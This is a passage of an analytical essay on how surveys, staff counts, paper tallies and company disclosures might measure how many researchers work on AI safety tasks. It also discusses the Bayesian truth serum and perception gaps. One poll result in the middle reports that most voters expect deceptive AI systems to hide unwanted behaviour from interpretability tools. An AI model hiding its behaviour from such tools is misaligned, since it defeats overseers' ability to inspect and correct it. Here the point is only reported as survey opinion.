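Noise can have a similar effect. *Cognitive uncertainty* points out that answers shift systematically towards the middle if people sometimes choose at random. If a quarter of respondents picked any number from 0 to 100 and the rest knew the right answer, the average prediction would be about 36%. The median would move less, which is one reason to prefer it. The organisers can also ask respondents how sure they are, and check whether the unsure ones give answers closer to 50%.

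A gap that disappears after this correction could still matter. Landy and colleagues note that the same distortion may affect people's decisions as well as their survey answers. A researcher who avoids the task because she thinks 40% of the field works on it might change her mind on seeing the real figure. But if she has a fair sense of how much work is going on and is just bad at turning it into a percentage, she will learn nothing new from the real figure. Asking respondents to rank several tasks by how many people work on them would help distinguish these cases, because a ranking doesn't require percentages.

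#### Under-reporting

The predictions may be right and the self-reports too low. If the predicted 40% is correct, 200 people work on the task, 43 more than the estimated 157. If all 43 are at labs, about one in four of the 180 lab employees counted as not working on the task must be hiding their work or misreading the definition. That is a lot of people, but not an absurd number if several labs treat the work as a trade secret.

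If this explanation is right, the gap should be mainly at labs, so the organisers can ask for separate predictions about lab staff and everyone else. If respondents overestimate both groups equally, secrecy is unlikely to be the main cause. The coin method and the list experiment test this more directly, and Fox and colleagues included a list experiment for that reason. In a field of 500, though, both methods may be too imprecise to detect a difference of 9 points.

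Another approach is to ask what percentage of the people who do this work would say so in the survey. If the answers average 78% and 31% of respondents report doing the work, the implied true share is 31% / 0.78, or about 40%. This would closely match the predictions, but the match shouldn't persuade anyone by itself, since both numbers rest on guesses by the same people. Fiedler and Schwarz made a similar point about the American survey, where psychologists' estimates of their colleagues' behaviour came close to the rates their colleagues admitted. They doubted that this showed any knowledge of what other psychologists did.

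### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a way of using predictions to reward honest answers to questions whose true answers nobody can check. He called it the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer it, and then receives a score with two parts. The information score depends only on the answer:

information score = ln(share who gave the answer / share that people predicted would give it)

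The predicted share is the geometric mean of the predictions, found by averaging their logarithms. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 25% of respondents say they work on the task and everyone predicted 40%. The formula uses the raw 25% because it scores people against the other respondents, so the predictions would also have to be about respondents.

- "Yes" scores ln(0.25 / 0.40) ≈ −0.47
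- "No" scores ln(0.75 / 0.60) ≈ +0.22

The prediction score, which rewards accuracy, is the sum of x × ln(y / x) over the possible answers, where x is the share of respondents giving each answer and y is the share the respondent predicted. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores below zero. In this example, where 25% answer "yes", predicting 40% scores 0.25 × ln(0.40 / 0.25) + 0.75 × ln(0.60 / 0.75), or about −0.05. With equal weight on the two parts of the score, a respondent who made that prediction totals −0.52 for answering "yes" or +0.17 for answering "no".

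The method penalises the 50 people who said yes, all of whom may be honest, but when they answered, they didn't know what the scores would be. The method relies on the tendency behind false consensus. Someone who works on the task takes her own case as evidence that the work is common, and expects others, who lack that evidence, to predict too low a share. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, and an honest "yes" to score well.

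Prelec proved that if everyone else is honest, honesty gives each respondent the highest expected score. The theorem assumes that respondents want to maximise that score, that there are enough of them, and that they began with the same beliefs about the field and differ only because of their own answers. This last assumption is doubtful in AI safety, where a lab employee may have seen ten internal projects that an outsider has never heard of. The theorem also doesn't establish that respondents will be honest, because honesty is only one equilibrium and they could settle on another.

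The scoring can also reward lying when there are few respondents. In an example from Witkowski and Parkes, everyone initially thinks there is a 70% chance that 80% of people would truthfully say yes, and a 30% chance that only 10% would. Someone whose true answer is yes then expects about 76% of the others to say yes. In a very large group, she expects an information score of +0.19 for telling the truth and −0.24 for lying. In a group of three, her total expected score is −0.45 for telling the truth and +0.30 for lying. Two hundred respondents may well be enough, but the number required depends on their initial beliefs, which the organisers don't know. The score also uses a logarithm, so a respondent who predicts 0% or 100% can receive minus infinity.

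Witkowski and Parkes designed a version for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three people and avoids infinite scores. It takes another respondent's prediction, raises it if the person being scored said yes or lowers it by the same amount if she said no, and then uses the quadratic rule to score the adjusted prediction against a third respondent's answer. If the other respondent predicted that 40% would say yes, her "yes" moves this to 80% and her "no" moves it to 0%. If she believes the third person will say yes with probability p, her expected score is 0.36 + 0.6p for saying yes and 1 − p for saying no, so she should say yes if p is above 40%. If the theory is right, p will be above 40% for people who work on the task and below 40% for people who don't. This version still assumes that everyone began with the same beliefs.

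In the largest test of the original method, *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017), online workers tossed a coin five times in private and earned one cent for each head they reported. Honest reporting should give 50% tails. Workers paid only for heads reported 43% tails, while those who could also earn a 50-cent bonus for a truth serum score in the top third reported 47%. With about 1,800 people or more in each group, this improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance.

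It is less clear that the mathematics produced this effect. Frank and colleagues told the workers that an algorithm from researchers at MIT would measure how truthful they were, but did not explain how it worked. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people the current score for each answer did not work significantly better than just telling them that the algorithm existed, so the threat of detection may have been enough. Machine learning researchers would probably look up the formula, and 50 cents would not persuade a lab employee to disclose a project if she could lose her job for it.

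## What surveys comparing predictions with answers have found

No survey found so far measures both AI researchers' own effort on a safety task and their predictions of the field's effort. The closest ones measure researchers' opinions and their predictions of colleagues' opinions. Outside AI, studies of psychologists and of the general public come closer, because participants reported what they had done, or would do, and estimated how many others would say the same.

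### Where AI researchers misjudge each other's opinions

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 members of the effective altruism community. The company recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, and the Effective Altruism Forum, according to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. It promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated statements of the form "I think X" on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and later rated the same statements in the form "I think the community believes X".

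The alignment researchers knew which kinds of research their colleagues found promising, but they were wrong about several other opinions. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can.)

| Subject | Respondents' own view | Their prediction of the community's view |
|---|---|---|
| Most promising research | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | The same order |
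| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most expect it |
| Alignment research and making AI more capable | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Making alignment more multidisciplinary | Over 55% in favour | Lukewarm |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not particularly hopeful |

In three of these four mistakes, respondents overestimated how worried their colleagues were. This may be because the most worried researchers also write the most.

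Respondents also overestimated how many of their colleagues considered high intelligence the most important quality for having an impact, and underestimated support for work ethic and the ability to collaborate. According to AE Studio's original post, effective altruists overestimated the value placed on intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and the effect was weaker among alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), a version of the post that covers only the alignment survey, gives the same factor for alignment researchers. The factor for alignment researchers is probably lower, because the original post is more specific about which group it means.

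The wording of the prediction questions makes the size of any error hard to judge. Suppose 60% of researchers agree with a statement, and every researcher knows this. If asked whether the community as a whole believes it, they could all reasonably choose "somewhat agree". A chart would then show 60% agreeing with the statement and 100% agreeing that the community believes it, even though nobody had made a mistake. AE Studio recognized part of this problem and suggested that a future survey let people predict the full distribution of answers. The errors about AGI and capabilities are harder to attribute to wording, because respondents were wrong about which way the community leaned.

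Michael and colleagues had already asked for percentages in their 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing. After stating their own view, respondents predicted what share of the field's active researchers would agree, choosing one of five bands such as 20–40%. The survey defined this group as everyone who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the past three years, so it was clearer than in AE Studio's survey whose opinions respondents were predicting.

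A large majority of respondents rejected the claim that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents greatly overestimated its popularity. They also predicted that larger hardware and datasets would be the most common answer to where the next decade's most influential advances would come from, but the most common answer was problem formulation and task design. They greatly underestimated how many of their colleagues wanted to learn more from neighbouring sciences, which resembles AE Studio's result on making alignment more multidisciplinary.

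The results cover 327 of the 6,323 people who met the definition, or about 5%. About 58% of these respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and Asian researchers were underrepresented. Predictions that didn't match the sample's answers may therefore have been correct about the field as a whole. This is more plausible where the gap between predictions and answers is small than for the large gaps that Michael and colleagues emphasise.

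A reader of AE Studio's post had similar doubts about its sample. The reader had quit the survey partway because it seemed long and many of the compulsory questions were uninteresting to them. They speculated that those who finished were mostly junior people with more time, and that the 18% who said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation might mostly run small, informal ones. AE Studio replied that about 80% of its alignment respondents had funding for their work, that about 75% had been doing it for over a year, and that they included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and many smaller organisations. It added that a $40 donation for about 15 minutes amounts to $160 an hour.

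The reply is good evidence that most respondents did alignment research, but weaker evidence that they were typical alignment researchers, because the list of labs would be the same if only one employee from each had responded. Like other surveys that recruit on forums, AE Studio's has no response rate. Its ranking of research directions has some outside support, because MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, reported that its applicants and prospective mentors for summer 2024 had similar priorities.

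A bigger limitation for anyone planning a coordination survey is that AE Studio asked which research was promising, not how people divided their time. Respondents' success with the ranking is mildly encouraging, but ranking research areas is easier than estimating how many people work in each. Someone could correctly say that more people work on evaluations than on theory and still overestimate the number working on theory fivefold.

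The effective altruists' mistakes suggest that people might predict their community's effort more accurately than its opinions. The respondents expected their community to rate AI and other existential risks as the most promising causes, with an average of 4.43 out of 5. The actual average was 3.84, and global health and animal welfare were rated higher. AE Studio noticed that the predictions matched the community's funding more closely than its opinions, and suggested that members were attributing large funders' priorities to everyone else. If AI safety researchers also judge their field by its funding, they may misjudge their colleagues' opinions but still have a roughly accurate picture of their work, because most people work on what gets funded. Funding wouldn't help them estimate how much work goes into projects that labs fund internally and keep secret.

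### Comparing predictions with an uncertain answer

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk for two probabilities. The first was the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The second was the chance of the same outcome because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. Bensinger reported in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) that 44 people replied. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the averages were about 30% and 40%.

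In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that, on a similar question, at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and two university groups would put the probability of such a failure above 10%. In the survey, 19 researchers said they worked at one of these organisations, and 11 of them (58%) answered the first question with a probability above 10%. If the true share had been 80%, a random sample of 19 would contain 11 or fewer such people only about 2% of the time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. But the sample wasn't random, and Bensinger thought opinion in the field had probably shifted since 2017. He also accepted that the result cast some doubt on his original claim.

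Before publishing the results, Bensinger posted the questions and invited readers to predict the answers. For the first question, one reader predicted an average of 14% and a median of 6%, and another predicted 18% and 10%. Both were too low. The second reader's own answer was 20%, the same as the actual median, so this reader would have predicted better by assuming that others had similar views. A third reader expected an average of about 20% for both questions, which was also too low. These few volunteers can't represent the field, but they erred in the opposite direction from Bensinger, who had expected more researchers to be worried than actually were.

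The first reader also predicted an average of 40% for MIRI employees and 7% for everyone else. The actual averages were 70% for those who said they worked at MIRI and about 19% for those who named another employer. The separate predictions show that the reader correctly expected MIRI employees to be far more pessimistic but underestimated both averages.

The median that these readers were trying to predict also depended on who ran the survey. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed a similar community at around the same time and got 75 responses. Their figures were lower than Bensinger's, with a median of 10% and an average of 23%, even though they asked about existential catastrophes due to AI in general, including those caused by misuse, which should have made the figures higher. One of the readers had wrongly predicted that same median of 10% for Bensinger's survey. Only one of the 43 people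 who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. Unlike Bensinger's respondents, theirs chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

A coordination survey could have the same problem. In the invented field, the median prediction was 40%, which was 9 points above the reweighted headcount share. If a second team used a different list of researchers and found a share of 40%, the gap would disappear even though nobody had changed their mind about the field.

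A difference between experts and other people can also look like a perception gap. In 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, ran polls on disputed questions about alignment. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) wrote that people they had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. A panel of 14 researchers first answered 14 of the polls in private. Anyone could then vote on the Effective Altruism Forum in those 14 polls and one more. The 15 public polls received 1,444 votes, an average of about 96 each.

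The two groups disagreed most about s-risks, the risks of astronomical suffering. The panel leaned towards agreeing that extra work on s-risks in AI was more important than extra work on existential risks (+1.2 on a scale from −5 to +5), while the public leaned towards disagreeing (−1.2). Among the public, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was almost evenly split.

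CaML didn't ask anyone to predict how other people would vote, so neither result is a perception gap. The panel may have known exactly what the public thought and disagreed with it. To test the intuitions that prompted the polls, CaML would have needed to add a question such as "What percentage of voters will agree?" to each poll.

The comparison is also a weak guide to how alignment researchers differ from other people. One reader pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and another on risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks), a far higher proportion than in alignment research generally. CaML agreed that the panel was more concerned with s-risks than the field was. Another critic complained that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what terms such as "post-AGI" and "animal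 suffering" meant. One voter changed an answer substantially after a comment explained what CaML had intended.

### From opinions to behaviour

The American survey of psychologists that Fiedler and Schwarz criticised is closer to a coordination survey, because it asked researchers about their own conduct and their colleagues'. It was emailed to 5,964 academic psychologists at major universities, and 2,155 (36%) responded. For each of ten questionable practices, respondents said whether they had ever done it, then estimated what percentage of other psychologists had and what percentage of those psychologists would admit it.

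The team promised to donate to charity for every respondent. In one group, the size of the donation depended on how truthful the answers were according to the Bayesian truth serum. The team told this group about the scoring and gave them a link to the original article, but didn't explain the details.

| Practice | Admitted it, ordinary group | Admitted it, truth serum group | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
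| Leaving some of a study's outcome measures out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% | 78% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% | 36% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% | 54% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 9% |

The truth serum group admitted to most practices at higher rates, but after a correction for testing ten practices, the difference was statistically significant only for the second and third in the table. The team assumed that higher admission rates were more honest, because few people would confess to something shameful they hadn't done. That assumption wouldn't hold in a coordination survey, where a researcher may want to claim work on a safety problem she has barely touched, so a method that produced more yes answers could be encouraging either honesty or exaggeration.

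The last column of the table is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three figures from the truth serum group: the share who admitted the practice, the average guess of how many colleagues had done it, and the share who admitted it divided by the guessed share who would admit it. For falsifying data, the first figure was 1.7% and the result was 9%, so the other two must have averaged roughly 20%. The 9% therefore depends mostly on psychologists' guesses about each other. Those guesses may be correct, but under the formula and weights used earlier for the pull towards the middle, someone who knew the true share was 1.7% would still answer about 12%.

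Organisers of a coordination survey shouldn't combine their figures in this way. In the invented field, the reported share is 31%, the median prediction is 40%, and dividing 31% by the 78% of people expected to admit the work also gives about 40%. The combined estimate would be about 37%. The median prediction would then be only 3 points too high instead of 9, because it had been used to calculate the figure it is tested against.

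In a smaller survey, the same researchers asked 133 people at a conference about their own use of 25 practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to an average of 3.8 practices, while those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to an average of 6.0. Apparently some people who had done something once or twice answered no when the only alternative was yes. Researchers who spend a few days a year on a safety task might do the same. Offering them a scale or asking for a percentage of their time would raise the headcount share but hardly change the time share.

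The surveys' definitions and the periods they covered had an even larger effect. Among those in the truth serum group who finished the survey, 94% admitted to at least one of the ten practices, compared with 18% when Fox and colleagues asked directly about any questionable practice in the past year. The shorter period, a year rather than a career, may not explain the whole gap. Psychologists in the earlier survey who admitted to a practice usually thought they had been justified, so they may not have considered it questionable. A prediction of 50% would be far from both results.

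The largest comparison of people's own answers with their predictions concerns climate change. In *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, using a random sample in each country, usually of about 1,000 people. Interviewers telephoned people in high-income countries and met them in person in low-income ones, according to a University of Bonn press release, *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024). Non-response and recruitment are less likely to account for these results than for those of most surveys of researchers, which have had weaker samples.

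Respondents said whether they would contribute 1% of their income to fighting climate change, then estimated how many people in their country would say yes. Our World in Data reports that 69% said yes, while the average estimate was 43%, or 26 percentage points lower. People underestimated their compatriots' willingness in every country. The pull towards the middle can explain only part of this gap, because under the same assumptions as before it would turn 69% into about 60%, and it could not produce an average below 50%.

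Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the error. Oxford researchers asked 191 attendees of the United Nations Environment Assembly to estimate what percentage of the world's population would say they were willing to pay for climate action, according to the university's Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment. The attendees included politicians, UN staff and at least 24 active negotiators. They underestimated willingness about as much as the general public did, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds*. However, they were predicting the answers of strangers, whereas AI safety researchers would be predicting those of colleagues, some of whom they know well.

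Saying that one would donate is also different from donating. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes experiments in which Kevin Tiede and colleagues measured both. They asked people whether they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, gave them the chance to do it, and then asked them to predict what other participants had said and done.

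| | Actual share | Average prediction | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would donate | 37% | 34% | −3 points |
| Donated | 4% | 23% | +19 points |

People were nearly right about what others said, but the same people were badly wrong about what others did. This is a reason not to treat AE Studio's ranking, or any other accurate prediction of opinions, as evidence that researchers know how much work their colleagues do. A survey of opinions can also get the direction of the error wrong. The first row alone suggests that people slightly underestimate their peers' commitment, but they greatly overestimated how many would act on it.

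Much of the 19-point error may be unrelated to climate change. The pull towards the middle alone would turn 4% into about 17%. Tiede's team found the same pattern when they asked about a range of policies and everyday behaviours. People who were involved in climate action, or who often discussed it and followed news about it, gave higher predictions for all of them, which is what false consensus would produce.

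The 4% may underestimate what people would do in ordinary life. Tiede told Milligan that more people might have donated if they had had more time to decide and could choose where the money went. Mauro Bertolotti, a social psychologist who was not involved in the study, doubted that such a simple, abstract experiment reflects how people decide to give to an environmental cause. A coordination survey avoids this problem by asking about work that researchers have already done, but it has no equivalent of WWF's donation records unless the organisers look for one.

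## Checking the answers against staff counts, papers and company disclosures

The nearest equivalents of WWF's donation records for a coordination survey are staff counts, counts of published papers, and companies' disclosures about their own teams. All three are often wrong, so the organisers need to know whether each tends to give too high or too low a figure before they treat a mismatch as evidence that respondents answered inaccurately.

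### Counting staff from public profiles

In September 2025 Stephen McAleese listed all the AI safety organisations he could find and estimated how many FTEs each one had. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the total at 604 FTEs in 67 active technical organisations, plus about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's original technical figure was 620 FTEs at 68 organisations, but a reader noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other.

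For each organisation, McAleese looked at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an "intuitive guess". For the labs, he relied partly on their research agendas and output, and counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. He estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together 15% of the technical total. One reader was surprised by how small the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese accepted that he could be underestimating the labs, and that they might have many other employees who sometimes work on safety.

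If a survey took its weights from a list that undercounts lab staff, the undercount would change its results a lot. In the invented field, putting the labs' share of researchers at 15% instead of 60% would lower the reweighted headcount share from 31% to 22%.

A more basic objection is that McAleese counted people at safety organisations rather than people who work on safety. One reader, who does technical safety research at a university, pointed out that much of this work happens at places that don't call themselves safety organisations. McAleese agreed, and said the count would entirely leave out a researcher who divides her time between testing language models on benchmarks and developing alignment methods. The list can also include too many people. It gave 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant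 to governing the most advanced AI. The first reader expected the list to miss more people than it wrongly included.

Another reader tried to estimate the size of the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022, McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but raised that figure to over 100 in the 2025 analysis. If each update adds people who had already been in the field for years, the latest count is probably too low as well. The reader suggested that the true figure might be 50–100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200.

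That is probably too large a correction, because McAleese had also changed the model. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from one person to its current size, but in 2025 assumed that it had always been its current size. An organisation founded in 2015 that had ten people in 2025 would be counted as having about two people in 2016 under the old assumption and ten under the new one, so the estimate for 2016 would have risen even if McAleese had found nobody new. The reported growth rate of 21% a year is also unreliable, because the new assumption leaves out any growth in existing organisations.

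McAleese's categories show how much the count depends on the definition. The two closest to the narrow definition, agent foundations (the theory of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason) and theoretical safety research, have 12 active FTEs between them, four of whom are at ARC. Interpretability and the safety of language models together have about 200. Nguyen and Barnett's "almost nobody" and Christiano's few hundred are both reasonable readings of the same spreadsheet. The spreadsheet can't be used to settle the count under the middle definition because its largest category is miscellaneous research.

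The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reports a count of safety staff at the labs alone in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). The labs had declined to give any figures, so Olson used Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to the column as republished by Mint, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%.

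This count is much broader than McAleese's. Glass.ai included people who keep AI systems secure or stop them from harming users' mental health, as well as temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties, who are outsiders paid to find flaws. The count could still have missed employees whose profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none of them supplied a better one.

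The 3.4% is also easy to misuse, because its denominator includes all employees, even accountants and salespeople. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If a lab with 2,000 employees, 68 of whom work on safety, hires 700 salespeople, its safety share falls from 3.4% to 2.5% even though nobody has left the safety teams. Comparing safety researchers with other researchers would better show how a lab divides its research effort.

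Headcount is also a poor measure of results, because a small team can achieve a lot. Olson notes that a core team of about a dozen people, at a company of about 4,000, did most of the work on protein folding that won DeepMind's Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize, though Olson uses the example to argue that companies get a lot of publicity from small humanitarian projects.

### Counting papers

Papers have the advantage that anyone can check whether they meet a definition. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search the preprint server arXiv for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They ended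 up with 80 papers and sorted each into the best-fitting category.

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
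| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control | 0 |

The search rules leave some work out. A paper by a university student whose supervisor works at a lab doesn't count unless it is on the lab's website, and the arXiv search misses papers whose titles lack the expected words. An earlier version of the study also wrongly excluded some relevant papers because of a mistake in the code, and Delaney and colleagues issued a correction.

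Companies with zeros in the table may still have been working on those problems, because they have several reasons not to publish. Delaney and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, so publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments. Describing a defence against misuse may help people get around it. Researchers may also not want to spend weeks writing a paper. Interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, but some robustness research is not, so labs may do more robustness research, relative to interpretability, than the table suggests.

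To judge whether a lack of papers reflected a lack of work, Delaney and colleagues considered if each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They concluded that companies had little reason to do much more work on model organisms, safety by design or the safety of interacting systems. This method is sensible, but it relies on their reading of the incentives and doesn't show what a company has actually done.

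A more recent count is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks has experts grade nine AI companies. It covers research that could plausibly help to prevent extreme harm from misaligned or misused AI:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
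| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For 2023 and 2024, this gives the three leading companies 56 papers, or about 2.3 a month, close to the 2.6 a month that Delaney and colleagues found over a slightly different period. The two teams agree on the rough volume, though they may not have chosen the same papers. The trend since then is less certain, because Zach Stein-Perlman of the watchdog AI Lab Watch compiled the list up to July 2025 and the institute's staff added the rest.

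Converting paper counts into staff counts requires an assumption about how much work each paper took. If each of Anthropic's 20 papers in 2025 took two years of full-time work, they represent 40 FTEs, which matches McAleese's estimate for the company. At one year per paper, they would represent 20 FTEs. Even if two years were right, the match would be weak evidence for his estimate, because McAleese partly based his figures for the labs on what they published.

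Comparing a company's safety papers with its other papers is even riskier. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke used a language model to classify, by title alone, 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 entries in Google DeepMind's list of publications. Finke reported that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. A reader replied that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't searched. Another pointed out that the labs publish very little of their work on making language models more capable, while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of unrelated science.

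Suppose a lab has 100 research projects on language models, and 20 of them are about safety. It publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the others, so 10 of its 18 papers, or 56%, are about safety. A second lab does the same mix of language model research and publishes it at the same rates, but it also publishes 30 papers on biology and physics, so only 10 of its 48 papers, or 21%, are about safety. Judged by their papers, the first lab looks almost three times as committed to safety, although both put 20% of their language model projects into it.

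Counts that go beyond the labs depend just as heavily on the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, tracks published research on AI and other technologies. It found 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation, or 21% of the world total. That implies a total of around 56,000, or more than 9,000 a year. McAleese's 604 FTEs would each have to write about 15 papers a year to reach that number, so ETO must be counting much research by people who aren't on McAleese's list.

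Some of those people are probably in China. Chinese organisations contributed to 12% of ETO's articles, and their annual output more than quadrupled over the period. But McAleese's technical list has only one research group at a Chinese university, with 10 FTEs. A search that relies on English-language team pages and LinkedIn tends to miss Chinese researchers. ETO's figures also lag, since the 2026 data described in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* stop at the end of 2024.

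All of these counts miss confidential lab work, failed projects and projects that are still going on, however broad the definition. Arb Research's catalogue has a similar bias towards work that people can write papers about. A researcher who says in a coordination survey that she works on the task may therefore well be telling the truth, even if she has published nothing on it.

### Asking the companies

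A lab knows its own staff better than any outsider does, so the obvious approach is to ask the lab. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute emailed nine companies a questionnaire for its index, asking about their whistleblowing policies, outside testing, internal use of new models, and safety teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) confirms. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of the eight companies covered in the previous edition took part.

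The staffing question was well designed. It asked companies with teams focused mainly on technical safety research to name each team and describe its work, separating the immediate safety of products from longer-term research. It then asked roughly how many full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers each team had, counting each person only once.

| Company | Teams | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
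| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | Not given |
| Meta | A preparedness, red teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | Not given |
| OpenAI | Two team leaders and eight subteams or projects | Not given |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10+ |

Only Z.ai gave a number, and its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's restrictions. Z.ai has no papers in the institute's count. Product safety work may produce no research papers, so the two results are compatible, but anyone who looked only at the papers might conclude that Z.ai had no safety staff.

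The other four companies may have had various reasons for not giving numbers. The questionnaire allowed them to skip questions and told them not to reveal anything confidential. They also knew the institute would publish their answers and show them to the experts grading the companies. A company might not want to be compared with its rivals if its team is small, or to reveal its plans if its team is large. It may also be hard to say who counts, as Anthropic suggested when it objected to Glass.ai's estimate.

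Even a complete set of answers would have left out employees who work on safety alongside their main job, because the question covered only teams focused on safety. Counting everyone on those teams would overstate the amount of safety work if they spent much of their time on product launches.

The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume they are true. Published answers can also contain simple mistakes. In the index's appendix, OpenAI's entry for one question describes changes to Google's 3.1 Pro model, in the same words as Google DeepMind's entry.

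### Comparing the sources

When two sources disagree, the first step is to convert their figures to the same unit, for the same people and period. The second is to list what each source is known to leave out or wrongly include, and estimate how much that changes its figure. Any remaining difference may be because the sources define the work differently or because some of the work is secret.

McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 safety FTEs in September 2025, and Glass.ai found 119 people there in March 2026. Both were trying to count people who work on safety full time, so the units are nearly the same. If the company's teams grew at McAleese's rate of 21% a year, 40 FTEs would have become about 44 by March, which leaves a difference of 75. Much of that is probably due to Glass.ai's broader definition, which included security staff, product safety and temporary fellows. McAleese's guess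 may also have been too low by his own definition.

Both counts relied on public information, so the difference between them can't be evidence of secret projects, and a match wouldn't have ruled such projects out. Anthropic's claim that the true number is well above 119 might be correct, but nobody outside the company can test it until Anthropic gives a number and explains whom it includes.

The organisers in the invented field have more to work with. They estimated that 120 lab employees work on the task under the middle definition. If these people spend an average of 40% of their time on it, the survey puts the labs' effort at 48 FTEs. The organisers then collect three outside records for the same year:

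| Source | What it shows | In FTEs | Known omission | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public profiles | 60 people on teams that work on the task, for 60% of their time | 36 | People on other teams, who supply a fifth of the effort | 45 |
| Company disclosures | 25 FTEs at labs that employ half of all lab researchers | 25 | The labs that didn't answer | 50 |
| Papers | 15 papers that took an average of 1.6 years of full-time work | 24 | Unpublished work, which respondents put at a third of the total | 36 |

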